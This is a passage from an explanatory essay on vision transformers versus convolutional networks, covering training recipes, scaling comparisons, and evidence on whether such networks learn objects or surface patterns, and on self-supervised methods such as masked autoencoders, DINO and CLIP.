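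That conclusion rests on two comparisons that later researchers revisited. ViTs may have needed all those images only because nobody yet knew how to train them on fewer. The ResNet design dated from 2015, so a more modern convolutional network might have performed as well.

### Better training instead of more images

The first of these doubts proved justified within months. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the unchanged ViT-B/16 architecture on ImageNet alone. Their model, DeiT, scored 83.1%, against 77.9% for the original at the same resolution. Training took 53 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips, plus 20 hours of fine-tuning.

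Much of the gain came from data augmentation, which alters the training pictures at random so that the network rarely processes exactly the same one twice. One method, Mixup, blends two photographs and their labels, and another, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. Touvron and colleagues tested parts of their training method by removing or replacing them. Before fine-tuning at the higher resolution, DeiT scored 81.8%. It scored 75.8% without Mixup and CutMix, and 74.5% with SGD, the usual optimizer for ResNets. Both drops are larger than the "few percentage points" by which ViTs had trailed ResNets in 2020.

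DeiT still relied on assumptions about images, but its developers supplied them through the training data instead of the architecture. Training a network on cropped, recoloured and partly covered pictures of cats, all labelled "cat", teaches it that these changes don't matter. Touvron and colleagues say that transformers need more data than convolutional networks, and describe using heavy augmentation to compensate.

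Their best result also had help from a convolutional network. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the answers of an already trained "teacher" as well as the correct labels. With a convolutional teacher and a long training run, DeiT reached 85.2%, which is above the 84.15% that the same architecture had reached after pre-training on all of JFT-300M. A transformer was a poorer teacher:

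| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (DeiT-B) | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Convolutional (RegNetY-4GF) | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Convolutional (RegNetY-16GF) | 82.9% | 83.1% |

The student performed better with the weaker convolutional network in the second row as its teacher than with the stronger transformer. Touvron and colleagues think this is probably because the student acquires convolution's inductive bias through the teacher's answers. If so, the bias was still useful with 1.3 million training images, and a transformer could acquire it without having any convolutional layers.

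Training methods have kept improving. *A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Steiner and colleagues in which well-tuned augmentation and regularization (measures against overfitting) could generally replace about nine tenths of the training data. In the ViT-5 paper, Wang and colleagues trained the plain 2020 design at Large size on ImageNet alone and got 84.85%, up from 76.53% in 2020. Better training therefore added more than eight points without more training images.

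Vision transformers still do worse than convolutional networks on small datasets, though the gap has shrunk. When Touvron and colleagues trained only on the 50,000 small images of CIFAR-10, DeiT scored 97.5% and a convolutional network 98.0%. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports that ViTs are notably less accurate than ResNets when both start from random weights.

In *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) used 40 computer-generated forest scenes to train 64 networks from scratch to outline trees and estimate their distance, as a pruning robot must. Convolutional and hybrid designs did best, and three of the four plain vision transformers learned to label almost everything as tree. But all 64 networks had the same training schedule and learning rate, and DeiT had already shown how badly a ViT can do with unsuitable settings. The test set also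 had only five independent scenes, and the older convolutional networks alone ranged from second place almost to last. The result is a good reason not to train a plain ViT on a small dataset with default settings, but it doesn't establish a general ranking of architectures.

### Giving convolution the same treatment

Training methods used for vision transformers also improved a convolutional network. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with these methods, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% before they changed anything in the network.

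Then they altered the design step by step, copying features of the Swin Transformer, a descendant of the ViT that restricts attention to small windows and so brings back some of convolution's locality. They:

- redistributed the layers between the network's stages (79.4%)
- cut the image into small patches at the start, as a ViT does (79.5%)
- used filters that process each feature map separately and made the network wider (80.5%)
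- rearranged the layers and enlarged the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 (80.6%)
- removed most of the simple functions between layers (81.3%)
- changed the normalization and the way the network shrinks its maps (82.0%)

A Swin Transformer that needs the same amount of computation scored 81.3%. The new network, ConvNeXt, had overtaken it without any attention.

No single step explains the gap. Larger filters gained only 0.7 points over small filters in the same layout, and filters larger than 7 by 7 brought no further gain, which suggests that the transformer's main advantage wasn't combining information over long distances. The biggest gain came from the first step, the change in training. Liu and colleagues point out that all their choices came from vision transformers, though researchers had also tried each one separately in convolutional networks. So researchers did learn something from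 transformers about building vision networks, even if attention itself wasn't essential.

Swin borrows ideas from convolutional networks, so a comparison with the plain ViT is more telling. Liu and colleagues built a version of ConvNeXt with the ViT's layout, which keeps the same 14 by 14 grid from the first layer to the last, and matched the number of weights and operations. When trained on ImageNet alone, the two designs performed almost equally at all three sizes. The convolutional versions scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, and the ViTs scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%.

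The 2020 conclusion that ViTs pull ahead could still hold for very large datasets. Liu and colleagues found ConvNeXt again level with Swin or slightly better on up to 14 million images, but that is far short of JFT-300M. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, tested the claim on JFT-4B, a collection of about 4 billion labelled images. It used NFNets, a purely convolutional family that appeared at about the same time as the ViT.

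The NFNets' error fell steadily as the computing budget grew, following a scaling law like those known from language models. The best one, which had needed about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, scored 90.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Smith and colleagues estimated that one of the strongest ViTs, which scored 90.2%, would have needed 120,000 core-hours on the same chips, and another, which scored 90.45%, would have needed 280,000. Lucas Beyer, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, supplied speed estimates for the ViTs.

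This shows a draw rather than a victory for convolution, because the ViTs had learned from an earlier version of the collection with 3 billion images, and NFNets are optimized for TPU-v4 chips and do less well on other hardware. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that ViTs scale better. Smith and colleagues found "no strong evidence to suggest that pre-trained ViTs outperform pre-trained ConvNets" in a fair test, and suggested that the belief came from comparisons with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet. The controlled study of 2020 had also used ResNets, lightly modified.

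The claim that "large scale training trumps inductive bias" is therefore about half right. A ViT with enough data can do without convolution's assumptions, but those assumptions don't handicap a good convolutional network, even one trained on 4 billion images. Both kinds of network need data, computing power and a suitable training recipe.

### Which scores can be compared

It is easy to get this wrong when reading about vision models, because papers report accuracy on the same ImageNet test for networks that learned from very different amounts of data:

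| Network | Type | Training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, as trained in 2020 | transformer | 1.3 million | 76.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 1.3 million | 85.5% |
| ViT-5-L | transformer | 1.3 million | 86.0% |
| NFNet-F5 | convolutional | 1.3 million | 86.8% |
| ViT-L/16, as trained in 2020 | transformer | 303 million | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 14 million | 87.5% |
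| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 4 billion | 90.4% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 3 billion | 90.45% |

Accuracy scores are worth comparing only between networks with the same training data, and even then image resolution, network size and the training recipe can account for a difference of a point or two. ConvNeXt-L's 85.5% is lower than ViT-L/16's 87.1% but much higher than its 76.5%, and neither comparison shows which architecture is better.

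Wang and colleagues published ViT-5 in February 2026. It keeps the ViT's alternation of attention and feed-forward networks and updates the parts around them, mostly with techniques from newer language models. Trained only on ImageNet, the Large version scored 86.0%, against 85.5% for ConvNeXt-L, the best convolutional network in their comparison. Both models used the same training data and resolution, but ViT-5-L has about one and a half times as many weights and uses 1.9 times as many operations per image. The Base versions of the two networks are closer in size. ViT-5 scored 85.4% and ConvNeXt 85.1%, with ViT-5 using about a quarter more computation.

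ConvNeXt-L was also not the strongest convolutional network available. Liu and colleagues had already listed an EfficientNetV2 with 85.7% from ImageNet alone, and Smith and colleagues cite a 2021 result of 86.8% for NFNet-F5, also without extra data. So ViT-5 shows that plain vision transformers had room to improve and are now fully competitive on a dataset that was once too small for them, though not that they have overtaken convolutional networks.

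The transformer architecture works for both text and images, but the best components for text aren't automatically the best for images. In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues tried the combinations of components used in several language models, including Llama and Gemma. All of them were more accurate than the plain 2020 design (85.6% to 85.8%, against 84.85%), but none matched the combination chosen for images. SwiGLU, a type of feed-forward network that is standard in language models, lowered accuracy when combined with one of the other changes.

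### Neither convolution nor attention

Newer designs don't rely mainly on convolution or attention to combine information. A state space model processes the patches one after another, updating a fixed-size summary with each patch. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of patches, while that of attention grows with the square of the number. VMamba, a state space model for images, scans the grid of patches in four directions so that information can travel both ways along rows and columns.

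Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, compared such models with ViTs inside vision-language models, which take in an image and a question and answer in text. They joined each image network to the same language model through a small connector, then trained everything except the image network. All the image networks had learned from ImageNet alone, at the same resolution, and passed on 196 vectors per image. Averaged over tests of answering questions and locating objects, the best VMamba scored 59.3 and the best ViT 52.0. VMamba's lead was much larger in locating objects (39.2 against 17.8) than in answering questions (62.4 against 57.3).

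Classification rewards a network for naming the main object, wherever it is. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla suspect that a ViT trained this way loses much of its information about position, while VMamba's scanning preserves it. Further training supports their view that the task was a large part of the problem. A ViT-Base's overall score rose from 51.4 to 60.4 after it also trained on object detection, though it also received larger images and passed on about twenty times as many vectors. The comparison leaves out training on captions or without labels, the kinds of pre-training that helped ViTs most in their additional experiments, because no state space networks trained in those ways were available. The study shows that a ViT is a poor choice after classification pre-training, but VMamba might not beat the ViTs people actually use.

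It isn't clear that the state space mechanism is needed either. *Norm or Direction?* (Yu and Park, 2026) compared VMamba with MambaOut, which replaces the mechanism with 7 by 7 convolutions. On ImageNet, MambaOut scored 81.5% and VMamba 81.3%. VMamba led by 0.1 points on much larger images, and its lead was clearer in outlining objects after full fine-tuning, at 47.9 to 47.1 on one benchmark and 81.6 to 79.2 on another. *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a design whose internal memories change as it scans an image, including those that control how fast the others change. It also reports competitive results on ImageNet.

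Comparisons with the human brain give similar results. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) summarizes a large 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues that tested how well different networks predict activity in the human visual system. Under matched training, convolutional networks and ViTs did about equally well, and the training data and task mattered more than the architecture.

Attention is sufficient for recognizing images, given enough data or a good enough training recipe, but it isn't necessary. Most vision-language models still use ViTs. One practical reason, which Smith and colleagues acknowledge, is that transformers let engineers use similar components for several kinds of data. That would be useful even if ViTs were no better at vision.

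If a transformer can learn to classify photographs as well as networks designed for that purpose, that already counts against the idea that the transformer is a language machine. The case against "AI only manipulates text" therefore doesn't depend on ViTs being the best vision networks. If NFNet or ConvNeXt does the job just as well, that also counts against the claim, because both are neural networks with even less connection to language.

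## Does the network learn objects or only surface patterns?

A sceptic can accept that vision transformers process images without any text and still say that they only match patterns of pixels. On this view, a network outputs "cat" because training images with a certain kind of fur usually had that label, and nothing in the network represents an animal. High accuracy on ImageNet doesn't rule this out, because surface patterns alone are enough to identify many of the images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a convolutional network that could use only windows of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how distant windows fit together. The right label was among its top five guesses for 70.0% of the test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

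Researchers have investigated whether ViTs learn more than surface patterns by examining the numbers inside trained networks and by testing networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another.

### What a ViT learns about space

A ViT's position embeddings start out with no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together had similar embeddings, and so did patches in the same row or column. The network had learned the grid, which probably explains why position embeddings designed for two dimensions didn't improve accuracy. A sceptic can accept this result and still hold that the network learns only surface patterns. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so pixel statistics are enough to reveal the grid, and the grid describes the positions of patches, not the objects in the image.

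"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" distinguished the local heads in the early layers from the far-reaching ones by averaging the distance between a patch and the patches it takes information from, weighted by attention. Local attention was less pronounced in hybrids, where convolution had already processed the image, so the local heads apparently serve a similar function to early convolutional layers.

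Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that this local attention depends on the amount of training data. In large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, the early heads did not learn to attend locally, and those networks were also much less accurate. They then compared ViTs with ResNets using centered kernel alignment, which scores how closely two layers agree on which images are similar. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, and the last third of the ViT's layers had no close counterpart in the ResNet. The ViT's patch vectors also stayed closely tied to their own places in the image up to the last layer, while the ResNet's vectors became less tied to specific locations.

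So the two kinds of network reach similar accuracy in different ways. But Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure reduces a comparison of whole layers to one number. It also can't show what either network represents. For example, a network's first layer could gather information from the whole image, but only about texture.

### Registers

Some tokens in large ViTs largely stop describing their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examines these tokens in DINOv2, a family of ViTs that Meta trained on pictures without labels or captions. In the largest model, about 2% of the patch vectors had a norm (length) roughly ten times the usual one. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

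A linear probe identified an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for an outlier. Outliers were also less useful for reconstructing the pixels of their patch, but more useful for classifying the whole image. A classifier trained to tell aircraft apart scored 17.1% when given one ordinary token and 79.1% when given one outlier. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet, where the scores were 65.8% and 69.0%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network learns to detect patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

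To test this, they gave the network a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The outliers disappeared. A method that locates objects from a network's patch features alone, without labelled examples, then improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

Later work confirms the basic finding but complicates the explanation. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced the results for the largest DINOv2. Within the DINOv2 family, Darcet and colleagues had seen outliers only in the three largest models. But both teams found them in fairly small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so size alone doesn't explain them. In Swin and another ViT that shrinks its grid from stage to stage, the outliers held different kinds of information.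 *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces outliers to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward networks. Nobody has yet explained why training produces them.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report that registers hold information about objects and outliers hold information about texture and background. Removing the five most active features they had found in the registers lowered the similarity between the network's original and altered output by 48%, compared with 0.3% for outliers. However, removing the five least active register features lowered it by 47%, so the drop is weak evidence of what the features mean. They also used the small DINOv2 and counted the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues had found no real outliers in that model, so the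 comparison may be between registers and fairly ordinary patches.

Registers show that a ViT keeps a running summary of the whole picture, which a network that only matched local patterns would hardly need. This isn't yet evidence that the ViT learns objects, because the summary could record only surface patterns, such as a lot of grass and some fur.

### Which patches belong together

A more direct test is whether the network represents that two patches are parts of the same thing. Psychologists call this grouping object binding, and some have argued that ViTs lack the machinery for it. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, took pairs of patch vectors from frozen networks and trained a small probe to estimate the probability that both patches lay on the same object:

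$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two vectors, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always output "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | What it learned from | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (ViT-Large) | images alone, by filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |
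| CLIP (ViT-Large) | images with captions | 82.9% |
| Supervised ViT-Large | images with class labels | 84.2% |
| DINOv2-Large | images alone, by matching altered views of a picture | 90.2% |

All four networks are vision transformers, so the differences come mainly from training. The best result came from a network trained without any text, which counts against the view that a network needs language to learn objects.

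Li and colleagues also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike, such as red surfaces. In the middle layers, it separated the individual objects, including the identical cars. Towards the final layers, it increasingly grouped all the cars together, as if by category rather than by individual object.

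A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To check whether the network used it, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each vector that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Inserting the correct grouping instead raised it to 37.0%. This suggests the information is useful, but shuffling may also have damaged other information in the same numbers. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

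The overall accuracy also hides a large weakness. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, looked only at pairs from the same object and found that the probe recognized 97.5% of them on objects covering two to four patches, but 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more. The main reason is distance. The probability that the probe joins two patches of one object roughly follows

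$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where $d$ is the distance between them in patches. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on a collection of everyday photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5, so the first term shrinks by almost two thirds with every 5.5 patches. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, where it levelled off near the constant $c$.

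Singal says that some fading is expected, since nearby patches look alike. The part that doesn't fade seems to track the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap for a classifier that only measured how similar the vectors were. Grouping two distant cars because both are cars takes more than matching surfaces, but it also means failing to distinguish one car from the other. The networks did pass some other tests. The probe joined a part such as a handle to its mug as readily as it joined two patches of the mug, and partly hidden objects were no harder once Singal had allowed for their size.

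These results about pairs of patches show that good ViTs represent something about which patches go together, mostly over short distances, but not that the models form one lasting representation for each object.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known test from outside the network forces a choice between shape and surface. Geirhos and colleagues used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then had to choose among 16 categories. "Shape bias" is the share of shape answers among all the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

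| Observer | Training images | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | not applicable | 95.9% |
| ViT-22B | about 4 billion photographs, then ImageNet | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet repainted in the style of random paintings | 81% |
| AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner | ImageNet | 42.9% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22.1% |
| VGG-16, another convolutional network | ImageNet | 17.2% |

People see the cat with elephant skin as a cat, but the standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 63.9%. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on repainted ImageNet pictures, whose textures no longer indicated the object, it classified mostly by shape. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the 87% shape bias, the highest on record for a vision model at the time. Its model, ViT-22B, has about 35 times as many weights as the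 largest ViT from 2020. ViT-22B was trained on much more data than the ordinary ResNet-50, so the gap between them can't be attributed to attention, and the result with repainted ImageNet shows how much the training pictures matter.

Adding a language model doesn't reliably increase shape bias either. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models on the same images. InstructBLIP, one of the more shape-biased models, had a shape bias of 68% when answering questions. Using a larger language model in the same kind of system raised or lowered the score by a few points.

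The test has drawn heavy criticism. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. In practice, when convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. People also disagreed a good deal about what the textures were. A shape bias of 87% therefore shows that ViT-22B usually picks shape over texture when it gets one of them right, but it is a much weaker measure of how well the network recognizes shapes.

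Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead. They smoothed away texture, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, and measured how much of its original accuracy each observer kept:

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
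| ResNet-50, modern training | not given here | not given here | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | not given here | not given here | 65% |
| People | not given here | not given here | 76% |

If the basic ResNet-50 had relied mainly on texture, shuffling small pieces of an image should have done little harm, since each piece keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, though shuffling also creates false edges, which could account for some of the harm. Their experiments also suggest that modern training, ConvNeXt and ViTs reduce the reliance on local shape, and that networks trained on images with captions come closest to people. The usual account, that convolutional networks rely on texture and people rely on shape, is therefore too simple. But a network that recognizes an ear or a wheel may not recognize how the parts fit together.

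### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Two observers can be equally accurate and get completely different pictures wrong. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide, after correcting for chance. If their accuracies are $m$ and $p$ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share $c_{\text{exp}} = mp + (1-m)(1-p)$ of the images. With $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the share actually observed, the score is

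$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of images by chance. If they agree on 95%, $\kappa$ is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, and each observer is wrong on half of the images the other gets wrong.

*LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people, and describes the differences in behaviour as "still quite large". *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's errors on distorted images matched other people's errors better than those of almost any model.

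People don't all agree with each other, though. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which tested 45 models on silhouettes, $\kappa$ between pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A low score can also mean either that a model makes different errors from people or that it makes very few. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that a model that gets nearly everything right on distorted images must have a $\kappa$ close to zero, because it has hardly any errors to share with people. The same paper reports that filtering out fine detail makes models behave more like people, so part of the difference probably comes from detail that people don't use.

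Comparisons with the brain are also hard to interpret, because a network can predict what a brain or a person does without arriving at it in the same way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that networks trained to perform well are the best available predictors of activity in biological neurons, but that researchers dispute whether this makes them good models of human vision. There is also some overlap in how people and networks group parts of an image. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Adeli and colleagues in which people judged whether two dots lay on the same object, and the similarity of patch features in self-supervised ViTs supported the same groupings.

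Different errors show that networks use different evidence, but that evidence could be about objects or surfaces, so the errors don't prove that networks haven't learned objects.

### Shortcuts and changed conditions

The sceptic's best evidence comes from cases where a cue that worked in training stops working. Adversarial images are the extreme case. Someone with access to a network's weights can calculate a change to the pixels, too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network call a cat an elephant. The cat's outline hasn't changed, so the network must be relying on something besides the outline. But a network can use faint patterns that people ignore and also represent which patches belong together, as the binding experiments suggest.

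Larger models trained on more data cope better with ordinary distortions such as noise and blur. On a standard set of corrupted ImageNet pictures, ViT-22B scored 83.7% and a ViT-L/32 scored 70.1%. But *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* found that people's accuracy still varies less across types of distortion than models' accuracy does. A model can handle one type of distortion well and another badly, as one would expect if it relied on cues that only some distortions destroy.

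How much a network relies on such shortcuts depends partly on what its training rewards. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures, and it was more robust than the standard one to every distortion they tried except blur, though its training included none of them. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images rely more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture, than networks for everyday photographs. Colour and texture may well be the most useful cues for those tasks, so relying on a surface pattern is not always a failure to learn something better.

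## What can these networks learn from images without any text?

A critic can still object that the 2020 vision transformer's training included human language in the form of ImageNet's labels. Researchers can test this objection with self-supervised learning, which needs no labels and which image GPT also used.

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues briefly tried training ViT-Base without labels. They corrupted half of a picture's patch embeddings, mostly by replacing them with a learned "mask" vector, and trained the network to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch. After fine-tuning with labels, it scored 79.9% on ImageNet, which was 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pre-training with labels. Average colour is easy to predict, though, since a network can fill in a hidden patch of sky from the blue around it.

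### Filling in hidden patches

Masked autoencoding, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the task harder by hiding more of the picture and asking for all the missing pixels. With a 224-pixel picture and the usual 196 patches, it works like this:

1. A program removes 147 patches (75%) at random.
2. The encoder, an ordinary ViT, processes only the 49 that remain, with their position embeddings.
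3. A learned mask vector goes into each gap, also with a position embedding, and a smaller transformer called the decoder processes all 196 vectors.
4. For each hidden patch the decoder outputs 768 numbers, its estimate of the pixel values. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error.

If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x^i$ the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}^i$ the estimate, the error is

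$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}^i - x^i \rVert^2$$

Researchers then discard the decoder and keep the encoder. Because neighbouring patches look alike, the network could fill a few gaps well by blending the surrounding colours, but when three quarters of a dog is missing, it helps to have learned how a dog's parts fit together. Hiding so much of the image also saves computation, since attention in the encoder compares about a sixteenth as many pairs of patches.

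The weakness of masked autoencoders is that training counts every pixel equally, so it pushes the network to learn the texture of a lawn as much as the shape of the dog on it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a strong starting point for fine-tuning, but they do less well when frozen. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a linear probe on a frozen ViT-Huge masked autoencoder scored 76.6% on ImageNet, compared with 86.0% for DINOv2, although DINOv2 is larger and learned from many more pictures.

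### Matching a slowly changing teacher

The DINO family, which Meta's researchers began in 2021, doesn't reconstruct pixels. It trains a network to give matching outputs for different parts of the same picture. There are two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and neither starts out knowing anything. With the settings of DINOv3, one training step goes as follows:

1. A program cuts ten crops from a picture, two large and eight small.
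2. The teacher processes the large crops, and the student processes all ten.
3. Each network turns its class token into scores for more than a quarter of a million categories, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The categories have no names, and nobody decides what belongs in them.
4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop move closer to the teacher's probabilities for another.
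5. The teacher's weights then move a tiny step towards the student's.

In symbols, with $P_t$ and $P_s$ for the teacher's and student's probabilities and $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ for their weights, steps 4 and 5 are

$$L = -\sum_k P_t(k)\,\log P_s(k), \qquad \theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$$

If $m$ is 0.999, the teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way toward the student's at each step, so they are a running average of the student's recent weights. This makes the teacher a steadier target than the student. If the student is given a small crop showing a cat's ear and the teacher is given a larger crop showing the whole cat, the student can match the teacher only if its output for the ear is similar to the teacher's output for the cat.

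The two networks could always agree without learning anything if they gave the same probabilities for every picture. Many earlier methods prevented this with negative examples, which are other pictures whose outputs must differ. *DINO-QPM* (2026) points out that DINO doesn't need them. The slow teacher helps with stability but doesn't rule out a constant output, so the original DINO also adjusted the teacher's scores in two ways.

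Suppose there are three categories instead of a quarter of a million, and the teacher's scores have lately averaged (5, 1, 0), so that category 1 wins for nearly every picture. A new picture gets (5.2, 1.0, 0.9). Subtracting the average, which is called centring, leaves (0.2, 0, 0.9), and category 3 now wins because this picture scores unusually high on it. Centring stops a single category from taking over, but alone it would push the networks towards another useless answer, equal probabilities for everything. The second adjustment, sharpening, prevents this by dividing the scores by a small number before the softmax, which concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring category. Dividing by 0.1 raises the probability of category 3 from 53% to 99.9%.

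DINOv3 replaces centring with rescaling the scores across a whole batch so that the categories are used about equally, and it adds a penalty that spreads the pictures' vectors apart. Like DINOv2, it borrows from masked autoencoding by hiding some patches in the student's crops and training the student to match the teacher's output for those patches rather than their pixels.

Training a very large network this way ran into a problem. When Siméoni and colleagues trained for longer, classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the network got worse at outlining objects. Patches with nothing to do with each other were ending up with similar vectors. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses the table of similarities between all pairs of patches in a picture. With the student's patch vectors stacked in $X_S$ and those of an earlier, less degraded teacher in $X_G$, all scaled to length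 1, the extra error term is

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert^2$$

The vectors can still change, as long as the similarities between patches stay close to what they were earlier. In tests of this step, the score for outlining objects on one benchmark rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed.

### Captions instead of labels

The main alternative to learning from images alone is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It keeps language but drops the fixed list of classes. According to *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the web. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces one vector. For a batch of $N$ pairs, a program computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every picture $i$ to every caption $j$. The error for picture $i$ is

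$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor. It is small when the picture is much closer to its own caption than to the others. The same calculation runs from captions to pictures, and CLIP averages the two. A constant answer would fail here, because then no picture could be matched with the right caption.

CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. Someone writes a short caption for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches the picture. This zero-shot method got 76.2% accuracy, the same as a ResNet-50 trained on the labels. A network trained only on images can't do this because it hasn't learned which names go with which images, but people can add that link afterwards. Siméoni and colleagues did so for DINOv3 by keeping it frozen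 and training a text encoder to match captions to its output, with two additional layers in between.

### What DINOv3 learned

Siméoni and colleagues took the largest DINOv3 model, which has 6.7 billion weights, kept its weights fixed, and trained decoders on its output for two standard tasks. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the system scored 66.1 mAP for detecting objects. On ADE20K, it scored 63.0 mIoU for segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to one of 150 categories such as "wall" and "car".

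Both measures depend on intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a predicted box and the true box are both 100 pixels square and one sits 20 pixels to the left of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. For segmentation, the two regions are the pixels the system assigned to a category and the pixels that belong to it. Averaging over the categories gives mean IoU, or mIoU. Because a rare category counts as much as "wall", and both missed and wrongly added pixels lower the score, an mIoU of 63.0 doesn't mean that 63% of pixels were right.

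Mean average precision (mAP) also accounts for confidence. For each category, a program goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident, counting a box as correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of that over the categories and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The box in the example would pass four of the ten thresholds.

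At the time, the detection score of 66.1 was the best in Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, just ahead of a fully fine-tuned system at 66.0, and the segmentation score of 63.0 equalled the record. Both scores come from running each image at several sizes and combining the results. With a single size, they were 65.6 and 62.6. In September 2026, *UltraBench 2*, a set of tests on ultrasound scans, still included DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline.

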